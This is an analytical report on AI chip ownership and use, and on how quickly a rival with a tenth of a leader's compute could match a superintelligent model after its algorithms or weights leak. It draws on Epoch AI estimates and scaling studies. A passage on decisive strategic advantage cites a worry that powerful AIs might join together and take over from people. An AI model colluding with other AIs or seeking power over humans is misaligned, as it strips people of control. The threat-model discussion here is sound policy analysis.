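# Control of AI chips and how quickly rivals could match a superintelligent leader

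## Why would chips matter if rivals had the same software?

AI developers train and run their models on specialised processors called AI chips. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and anyone who wants more has to wait for a factory to make them. Software, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy, and rivals can get it through a publication, a theft or an employee who changes jobs. So a developer could lose its software lead within a day and still hold most of the chips.

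Suppose a developer, the leader, has just built a superintelligent AI, one far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. A competitor, the rival, obtains the software but has only a tenth of the leader's chips. A gap of that size is plausible. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, put Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, though that compares two sites rather than total chip stocks. How much the rival gains depends on which software leaked and what the chips are used for.

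### What the chips do

Developers use chips mainly to train AI models and to run them. During training, the chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model is called inference, and many copies can run in parallel. Developers also use a good deal of compute on experiments to find better algorithms, which are the methods for training and running models.

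Because chips differ a lot in speed, the usual unit for comparing stocks of them is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. For its public database *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Real performance differs from these specification-sheet figures, and inference also depends on memory and the links between chips. A rival with a tenth of the leader's H100e might therefore manage somewhat more or less than a tenth of its work. The compute a developer can use also matters, and it may differ from what the developer owns. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic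 rent most of their compute from cloud companies.

Algorithms enter the sum as a multiplier. Effective compute is physical compute times the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so the gap between two developers has two factors:

*effective gap = (leader's chips ÷ rival's chips) × (leader's efficiency ÷ rival's efficiency)*

If a leader has ten times as many chips as its rival, and algorithms that get ten times as much out of each one, its advantage is a hundredfold. If the algorithms leak to the rival, the advantage falls to tenfold. The remaining advantage comes from having more chips, which a leak of algorithms can't change.

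In late 2024, the Chinese lab DeepSeek's V3 model matched OpenAI's GPT-4 for about a tenth of the training cost, and people concluded roughly that algorithms could become good enough to make compute unimportant. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, disputes this. It argues that developers use better algorithms to train bigger models and serve more users, and that no company working towards advanced AI has yet had enough compute. It adds that if scarcity were an advantage, countries would put tariffs on chip imports and companies would sell off their chips. This argument seems right about the past decade, but it is a weaker guide to a world with superintelligence. A rival might have a limited goal, such as keeping intruders out of its own computers, and a tenth of the leader's compute might be enough for that.

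### Two kinds of leak

If a rival gets only the algorithms, it knows how to build the superintelligence but still has to build it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, stress that a stolen training recipe is useful only to a thief with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. A thief without them might still sell the recipe to someone who has them. With a tenth of the leader's chips, our rival would need ten times as long for the same training run. It could finish sooner by training a smaller model or finding more chips.

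If the weights spread, a rival doesn't have to train the model itself. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with one of the RAND report's co-authors, Nevo cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4. Running a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, $78 million would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are old, and a superintelligence may cost far more to run, but they illustrate how much more it can cost to train a model than to use it. A rival with the weights needs only enough chips to run the model. With those chips, it has a superintelligence almost immediately, though it can run only about a tenth as many copies as the leader.

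Stolen weights give a rival one model, whereas stolen algorithms help with every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this makes some algorithms more valuable than the weights. But the weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them, and a rival running a stolen superintelligence could presumably use it to work on the missing algorithms.

Algorithms are harder to keep secret than model weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Experts at a 2025 RAND workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A rival is therefore probably more likely to get the algorithms than the weights, and it would then still need the computing power to train its own model.

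### Time lag and compute ratio

A rival can be behind the leader in time, in compute, or in both. The time lag is how long after the leader the rival reaches the same level of capability. The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the rival's at the same moment. If the leader has ten times the rival's compute and its weights leak to the rival on the day training ends, the lag is close to zero but the ratio is still ten. The rival has the same AI but can run fewer copies of it. If two developers have equal compute and one finds the crucial algorithm six months after the other, the ratio is one and the lag is six months. The slower developer has nothing comparable for half a year, and by then the leader has advanced further. Converting a ratio into months requires further assumptions about how fast chips and algorithms improve.

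Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, once missed a similar distinction. In a 2019 forum post, he argued that a leading AI project could hold or widen its lead through several years of very fast progress by hoarding its ideas. He withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time.

Kokotajlo's correction uses a toy model in which each project discovers new ideas at a rate proportional to the ideas it already has. If nobody shares, each project's stock of ideas grows exponentially, and the second project follows the same curve as the first after a fixed delay. The gap in ideas keeps widening while the lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart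 at the top. If 90% of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, which both projects can use, the leader's advantage in ideas grows slightly but it loses most of its lead in time. A rival that finds 30 ideas a year needs three years to match a stock of 90 private ideas, while one that finds 300 a year needs less than four months.

Chips fit this model badly because nobody can copy a stockpile of them. A leak can eliminate the leader's advantage in ideas, and with it how many months or years ahead it is, without changing how much compute it has relative to its rivals.

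### Why the size of the lead matters

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project might dictate the future. It could if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, which Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A project with this advantage might still be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail.

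The advantage also depends on the opposition. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A superintelligence with close rivals faces other AIs that can detect its intrusions, match its inventions and perhaps warn people about its plans, while one with a long lead may face only humans and much weaker machines. Close rivals don't guarantee human safety, though. In the discussion under his review, Kokotajlo worries that powerful AIs might join together and take over from people.

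For Bostrom, whether a lead is enough depends on the gap in capability between the first project and the next, which grows if AI improves very fast and shrinks if ideas spread. In past technology races, leaders were typically a few months to a few years ahead. Kokotajlo suggested that a 30-year lead would have been enough during the Industrial Revolution, so 0.3 to 3 years might be enough if progress were 10 to 100 times faster. He had not looked closely into the history, and when a reader asked whether the lead in ideas was the better measure, he answered "Maybe". Neither Bostrom nor Kokotajlo gives a threshold in terms of chips.

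Even a leak that includes the code may not close the gap immediately. One reader of Grace's guide asked why a group that could see a competitor's code wouldn't just run it. Another replied that the group might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might suit different computing resources. That mismatch could be a real obstacle for a rival with a tenth of the chips.

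In a sceptical passage in the same guide, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a head start still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter objected that a team could conquer the world by beating only a well-chosen part of it, such as its armies. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. By these estimates, a tenfold advantage in chips over one rival looks modest, at least if the rival has the same software and the rest of the world keeps competing.

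### Is hardware or software the scarce ingredient?

The idea that a hardware shortage might restrain an advanced AI is much older than the current AI industry. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a popular argument of the time that computers will cheaply exceed the brain's processing power, that this will bring human-level AI within about two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. The second step is the weak one. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), notes that hardware had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not increased nearly as much. Perhaps the real bottleneck was rare insights, and 10,000 researchers may not be able to produce in one year the insights that 1,000 could produce in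 ten.

How fast AI progresses after reaching human level depends on whether hardware or software was the bottleneck. If it was hardware, the first human-level AI will use about as much computing power as its builders can afford, leaving little for more copies, and progress from there can go only as fast as the supply of hardware grows. If it was software, hardware will have kept improving while researchers searched for the missing insight. This "hardware overhang" would make it possible to run many copies or very fast ones straight away, and progress could be sudden. An early breakthrough should therefore be gentler than a late one, which is the point of Sandberg's title.

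Sandberg was writing about the speed of the transition, but the argument also applies if the software leaks. A leader might have a million H100e and a rival 100,000. If one copy of the AI needs 500,000 H100e, the leader can run two copies and the rival cannot run even one at full speed. If a copy needs 100, the leader can run 10,000 copies and the rival 1,000. The leader has ten times the rival's compute in both cases, but the rival has a formidable workforce only in the second.

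Today's methods make a mixture of the two cases likely. Sandberg pictured an AI that strains the hardware when it runs. With current models, training takes far more compute than running a copy, so a developer can train the largest model its chips allow and still have enough capacity to run many copies. A rival that has to train its own model therefore needs much more compute than one that has stolen the weights. The overhang also affects what the leader can do next. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AIs able to do all AI research could plausibly drive accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips.

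### Would one project hold more compute than the others?

All of this assumes that the leader has far more chips than its rivals. Kokotajlo and Christiano debated this in the comments under the 2019 post. Christiano thought AI progress came mostly from compute, energy, data and ordinary software, and much less from the insights of a few brilliant people. In that case, Kokotajlo asked, wouldn't one project have more compute than the others and pull ahead for as long as its money lasted?

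Christiano saw two ways to read this and objected to both. On the first, the project has more compute than all the others combined. It must then already account for a large share of the world's spending, unless the market has badly mispriced compute, and that would make it a coalition of states and hardly a "project". On the second, the project has a small share of the world's compute, but more than anyone else. If that were enough to win, investors should have noticed and funded one giant project long before. Christiano asked what would cause such a huge market failure.

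Kokotajlo replied that he had meant the second reading, more compute than any particular competitor. He believed that DeepMind then had the largest compute budget of any AI project, and it was a tiny fraction of the world's total. He said he did not know whether his view implied a market failure, and he asked Christiano to explain the claim. They were closer on countries, with Christiano readily agreeing that a major power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily.

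A leader can have far more compute than any single rival and still have less than all its rivals combined. For example, a leader with ten times the compute of each of twenty rivals holds only a third of the total, and the rivals together hold twice as much as the leader. So a large lead over each rival doesn't require an absurd concentration of spending, but how much it protects the leader depends on whether the rivals can pool their chips.

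Christiano's challenge is still a good objection to the scenario in which a private company quietly outbuys everyone. It is weaker if the value of compute jumps unexpectedly. Writing under Grace's guide, Christiano had described such a case, in which a company with 0.01% of the world's resources suddenly has 90% because the world has re-evaluated what it owns. He thought this fairly unlikely. The challenge also assumes that anyone who sees what chips are worth can buy them. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so a Chinese developer can know exactly what they are worth and still be unable to get enough.

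## Who controls the computing power, and have those with the most led?

When Kokotajlo and Christiano debated whether one AI project could hold more compute than its competitors, neither had good figures on how much each project held. Epoch AI now publishes separate estimates for the companies that own AI chips and the developers that use them, and the rankings are quite different. Google owns nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI uses, but its AI lab may have less available than OpenAI does.

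### The owners

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone owned roughly a quarter of the world's total, equal to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Almost 4 million of that came from TPUs, the chips Google designs itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's total, not counting smuggled chips.

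Epoch AI has also put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, so it matters what a given figure includes. The 71% covers Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon chips sold since 2022, including some not yet installed. If a lab rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts them as the cloud company's.

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so estimates of their purchases start with the sellers. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the customers using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, Meta for about 13%, and Amazon and Google for about 9% each.

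OpenAI rents its chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the AI-chip rental company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Contracts typically last five years, so a lab that suddenly built a superintelligence could presumably keep using its rented chips for some time, but the chips' owner would decide who gets the next batch.

### The users

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American labs had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds rougher estimates for a year earlier. SpaceXAI is the lab formerly called xAI, which SpaceX has since bought.

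| Lab | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. Anthropic was very probably behind OpenAI.

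OpenAI's figure is one of the better grounded, because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its data centers can supply. That was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The computing capacity this power supports depends on which chips it runs. An H100 takes about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 takes about 2.1 kilowatts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a fleet of only GB200s would provide about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, and estimates 1.74 million H100e.

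OpenAI's spending provides a check on the estimate based on power. The company reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud compute in 2025, which implies about 1.64 million H100e at the rental prices of the time. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e based on spending and 384,000 based on power.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The main source is an OpenAI memo telling investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in comparing well with Anthropic. About half of Anthropic's capacity was probably Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. Adjusting for this gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100e.

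For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned and estimates that about 69% of it was running. Google has said that around half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Cloud customers also pay to use Gemini, Google's family of AI models, so Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used about 35% of the cloud half, as well as 57% of the other half. That makes 46% of the running fleet, or 1.58 million H100e. The interval is so wide because the two percentages are mostly guesswork. Meta's lab is hard to estimate for the same reason, since perhaps half of Meta's chips select the posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. SpaceXAI is easier because most of its chips were in two well-documented data centers in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2. Even so, the total from that documentation is 635,000 H100e, slightly above the figure in the announcement.

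Epoch AI's latest estimates for all five labs are for the end of 2025, and the order has probably changed since. By mid-2026, SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e, but it had leased some capacity to Anthropic, which left about 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend around $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which would make them about equal in power capacity.

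The compute ratios between these labs are small. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. So a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would have to come from outside this group.

The gaps in compute for research and training may have been smaller still. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025, while Anthropic put most of its compute spending into research and training. DeepMind may even have had more research compute than OpenAI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. But Google's own chips cost it much less than OpenAI pays to rent Nvidia's. Total compute still matters in a sudden race because a lab can move chips from customers to research, though it would lose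 revenue.

### Could two labs end up with most of it?

The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if chips take three months to install. The central estimates of the five labs' use add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of that. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were running and the labs' share is closer to half. The rest went to smaller AI developers, recommendation systems, image and video generators, biology, robotics and other uses.

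Christiano objects that a project with more compute than everyone else combined would already need a large share of the world's spending. No lab is close to having that much compute. OpenAI, probably the largest user, had between 10% and 15% of the total.

But OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than everyone else. To show where that could lead, Epoch AI imagines two labs that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Each year their share is multiplied by 4/3:

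*share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t*

The share rises to 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. Epoch AI gives the five-year figure as about 80%. The share would pass 100% during the sixth year, so the labs' growth would have to slow before then. The starting share of 20% is at the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025. If they start at 15%, they reach 63% after five years.

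The growth rates come from very little data. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calls the illustration naïve and doesn't think there is enough evidence for a stable trend. Much of the remaining compute is also committed under long contracts, and the price of renting a chip for an hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Once the two labs had most of the world's compute, they could grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling, they would then need the world's spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

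If the two labs did reach 84% and split it equally, each would have 42% of the world's compute, and everyone else together would have 16%. This would greatly weaken outsiders but give neither lab an advantage over the other. If one lab built a superintelligence and the software leaked to the other, the two would be evenly matched. If it leaked to everyone else instead, the leader would still have 2.6 times as much compute as all of them combined.

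### Have the biggest fleets produced the best models?

Microsoft and Amazon own many AI chips, but that has not been enough to give either company one of the world's best AI labs. Epoch AI judges that the labs inside Google and Meta are much more advanced than those inside Microsoft and Amazon, and presumably use much more compute. Microsoft and Amazon rent much of their compute to other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are a poor test of what a lab can do with many chips. Google and Meta are better tests because both gave their own labs about half of their compute.

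Google's results have swung widely. Its Gemini 3 model outperformed all rivals in late 2025 and prompted OpenAI to declare a "code red", an internal emergency (Fortune, 2026). According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both entered a leading index of AI capabilities in first place. But *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, ranked Google's models eighth or ninth by August 2026 (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026). By then, Google had quietly cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro and had just replaced DeepMind's leadership.

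Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, had fallen behind several companies with far fewer. Kan and colleagues blame a slow and timid culture, the departure of many leading researchers, and poor allocation of compute. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) points to staff anger over a Pentagon contract, though Google disputes that morale had hurt its models.

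The complaint about allocation means that compute is part of the explanation after all. Google sells and rents chips to DeepMind's competitors, and Kan and colleagues estimate that more than a fifth of TPUs shipping between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 will go to Anthropic in direct sales. Those sales came too late to cause the slump, which had already begun. But Google was also renting Anthropic hundreds of thousands of TPUs that DeepMind could have used.

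Kan and colleagues put Google's chance of returning to the top at basically zero and did not expect its next model, Gemini 4, to help. Less than eight weeks later, Google had Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis, the independent testing firm that runs the index, gave it a score of 53 in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That score matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, beat Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 23 points, and put Google back among the top three labs. Argon generated an average of 62,000 tokens per task, against 27,000 for Astra, so some of its success may have come from using more compute on each answer, although the compute used per token differs between models.

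Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organizational investment, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant overall acceleration of its AI research from AI itself. It's hard to know how much weight to give Google's explanation, because it doesn't separate the two causes and the lab has reasons to praise its own reorganization. In November, DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, complicated the explanation further by calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

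The timing slightly favours compute over the change of leadership as an explanation. FutureSearch notes that Alphabet had confirmed by July that it was training Gemini 4, in its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", and the new leadership took over only in August. But this is weak evidence, because a lab can reorganise long before it changes its leader.

Meta has achieved less with its chips. It owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI used, and its lab had about 1 million. In 2024 it trained Llama 3 405B with about twice as much compute as GPT-4, and late that year it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Its largest disclosed training run of 2025 used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, a model Meta never released. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then went on a hiring spree and promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher".

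At the end of 2025, Kan and colleagues still counted only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as leaders, and in May 2026 Epoch AI described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. By August, Kan and colleagues rated Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 above Google's latest release, Gemini 3.6 Flash, but Google was in a slump at the time. Meta may still catch up, since a lab needs time to turn new chips and staff into a better model. So far, though, its record is good evidence that a lab can have plenty of compute and still not lead.

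Anthropic did much better with less compute. At the end of 2024 it had about half as much as OpenAI or DeepMind, and probably a little less than Meta's lab. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent. The difference in spending overstates the difference in compute, because Anthropic used cheaper chips and may have added much of its capacity late in the year. By the end of 2025 it had about 68% as much compute as OpenAI, measured in H100 equivalents, and was one of the three leading labs. In September 2026 its models took the top two places on Terminal Bench 4, a test of AI agents. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 64%, Claude Opus 5.5 60%, GPT-6 Astra 59% and Gemini 4 Argon 57%.

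By that time Anthropic was no longer short of compute by the standards of 2025. Its good models had raised its annualized revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it was using the money to rent more chips. Anyone who compared the labs' chips with their rankings in late 2026 would find that Anthropic had plenty of chips and a high ranking, and might wrongly conclude that the chips came before the good models.

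SpaceXAI had about a third of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. Kan and colleagues also rated one of its models above Gemini 3.6 Flash in August 2026, but SpaceXAI has not led the field. SpaceX decided to lease a whole data center to Anthropic, which suggests that a shortage of chips wasn't its lab's main problem, though SpaceX may have wanted the $15 billion a year.

Leadership matches compute a little better when compute is measured by use instead of ownership. The three labs that probably used the most at the end of 2025 were the three that Kan and colleagues considered the leaders. But Anthropic and Meta's lab used such similar amounts that their order could easily be reversed, and five labs are too few to separate the effect of compute from that of staff, management and luck. That takes statistical comparisons of many more models. We also can't infer from these five labs how one with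 a tenth of the leader's compute would do, because none was that far behind.

They do suggest that a lab with 1.5 to 2.5 times as much compute can lose its lead to one with better methods or better management. The first developer to build a superintelligence may therefore not have the most chips, and if it doesn't, a leak of its algorithms could put a rival with more chips in front. Suppose Anthropic had matched OpenAI at the end of 2025 purely through better algorithms. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute, so Anthropic's algorithms would have had to be about 1.5 times as efficient. If they had then leaked to OpenAI, both labs would have had the same software, and OpenAI would have pulled ahead by a factor of about 1.5.

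## How much weaker are models trained with less compute?

Researchers can find out what a tenfold shortage of compute does to a model by looking beyond the five American labs to the hundreds of released models, whose training compute differs by factors of a thousand or more.

Suppose the leader's algorithms have leaked but its weights haven't, and the leader and a rival each train a model over the same period. If the rival has a tenth of the leader's compute, how much worse will its model be?

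### Better algorithms help everyone

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of programs that recognise objects in photographs. Training one to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips provided more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less computation.

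Pilz and his co-authors distinguish two effects of such improvements. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spender also advances. Because both happen at once, a small developer can reach the leader's earlier level and still be behind.

Their example has three actors: a large investor in compute, an ordinary company with a moderate budget, and an individual. All want "Capability X", which requires a certain level of performance, and at first none can afford it. After one round of improvements, the large investor can train a model with Capability X, and for a while it has a monopoly. A second round brings the capability within the company's budget, and a third brings it within the individual's. By then the large investor and the company both have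 much better models.

In this example, everyone's spending stays constant and everyone gets the improvements at the same time. In practice, leaders have increased their spending faster than others and kept many of their methods secret, both of which widen the gap.

Suppose Capability X is superintelligence. If the leader's training run only just crossed the threshold, a rival using the same algorithms and a tenth of the compute would fall short. The rival would need to train for longer, find more chips or wait for another tenfold improvement in efficiency. If the leader had used more than ten times the compute needed to cross the threshold, the rival would get a superintelligence on its first attempt, though a weaker one.

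Estimates of how fast the access effect works vary a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study in which algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a factor of 3 to 60. The performance effect is harder to estimate because it depends on how steeply performance rises with compute. Pilz and colleagues draw this relationship as a curve but don't quantify its slope.

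### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did estimate it. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test made up mostly of questions about academic knowledge. They worked out each model's training compute from its size and the amount of text in its training data. Then they fitted a regression that splits each result into parts:

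*log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + model*

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the score divided by the share of wrong answers, after a correction for lucky guesses. They are zero at a score of 50% and rise without limit as the score approaches 100%. The period term captures progress that reached all developers. The developer term captures what one company consistently does better than others (its "secret sauce"), and the model term captures what remains.

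Mertens and his co-authors attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between them, while shared progress in algorithms made each unit of compute only about 7.5 times as productive. The extra compute alone should have raised the score's log-odds by 2.9, but they rose by only 2.5 because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected given its size and developer.

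Technique mattered far more below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

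Differences in engineering can easily affect a model's performance as much as a tenfold shortage of compute. Across all 809 models, compute explained only about a third of the variation in scores. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could therefore match it through better technique, or the leader could waste its advantage on a poor training run. A leak makes it less likely that the rival has better technique, because the leader already has any technique the rival copied from it.

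With equal technique, only the coefficient on compute matters. A tenth of the compute lowers the log-odds by 0.79. If the leader's model scores 50%, its log-odds are 0 and the rival's are −0.79, which corresponds to a score of 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.79), or about 31%. The same calculation for higher scores gives a different impression:

| Leader's score | Rival's score with a tenth of the compute | Gap in percentage points | Rival's errors compared with the leader's |
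|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 19 | 1.4 times as many |
| 90% | 80% | 10 | 2.0 times as many |
| 99% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 2.2 times as many |

As the test gets easier for both models, the rival's score gets close to the leader's, but the rival makes more and more errors for each error the leader makes.

These figures are rough. Statistical uncertainty in the coefficient alone means the rival's 31% could be anywhere from about 24% to 40%. The coefficient is also smaller, at 0.47, among the 61 largest models from major developers, which are probably a better guide to a contest between two well-funded labs. With that coefficient, a score of 50% falls to 39%.

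The data have weaknesses too. OpenAI and other companies don't disclose how much compute they use, so the figures for some of the most important models are one website's estimates. When Mertens and his co-authors left those models out, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model of the last period. Compute was still the largest reason for its lead over Llama 2 70B, but it counted for only about twice as much as shared progress. They also relied mainly on a single test. On a second test, of difficult mathematics, compute was again the main factor at the frontier, but company technique mattered somewhat more than it had on the first.

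*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer check, with models released up to March 2026. It estimates roughly the best score, rather than the average, that developers achieve with a given amount of compute. This is closer to what a rival with excellent algorithms could expect. On four of six tests, this upper limit hardly moved from one generation of models to the next. Mathematics was the main exception. By the end of the period, the best models with 13 billion parameters could score about 94% on the mathematics test but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro. A small model can apparently learn to reason through school competition problems, but it has less room to store facts. A rival with less compute might therefore be closer to the leader in mathematics than in general knowledge.

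### The missing evidence on reinforcement learning

Mertens and his co-authors excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This is a serious limitation because developers now train their best models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Developers mainly scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, until 2023 and turned to reinforcement learning in 2024, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. When Mertens and his co-authors added ten reasoning models as a check, frontier progress depended less on training compute, but compute was still the biggest factor.

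Returns to reinforcement learning seem to level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits success rates with an S-shaped curve, in which they rise slowly, then steeply, then flatten out as compute increases. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would then do much worse than the leader if both were on the steep part of the curve, but nearly as well if both were on the flat part.

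Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that such curves predict later results more reliably for some training problems and subjects than for others. One of their models used an average of 3.2 different approaches per problem before reinforcement learning and 2.7 after it. Still, about one answer in eight after training used an approach that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the original model, though the approach may only have been rare before. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model can already do, a rival's smaller pretraining run would continue to hold it back.

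Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* takes a more generous view, in which reinforcement learning also lets models do things they couldn't do before, no matter how long they thought. But it says that the data on scaling is thin and that developers have probably become much more efficient at this kind of training since the first reasoning models. Any single estimate of how a tenfold compute shortage affects a late-2026 model deserves little confidence.

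### Do leaked algorithms work as well on fewer chips?

It may be wrong to assume, as this report has so far, that a better algorithm multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the 2025 experiments and other published results could account for less than a hundredfold improvement.

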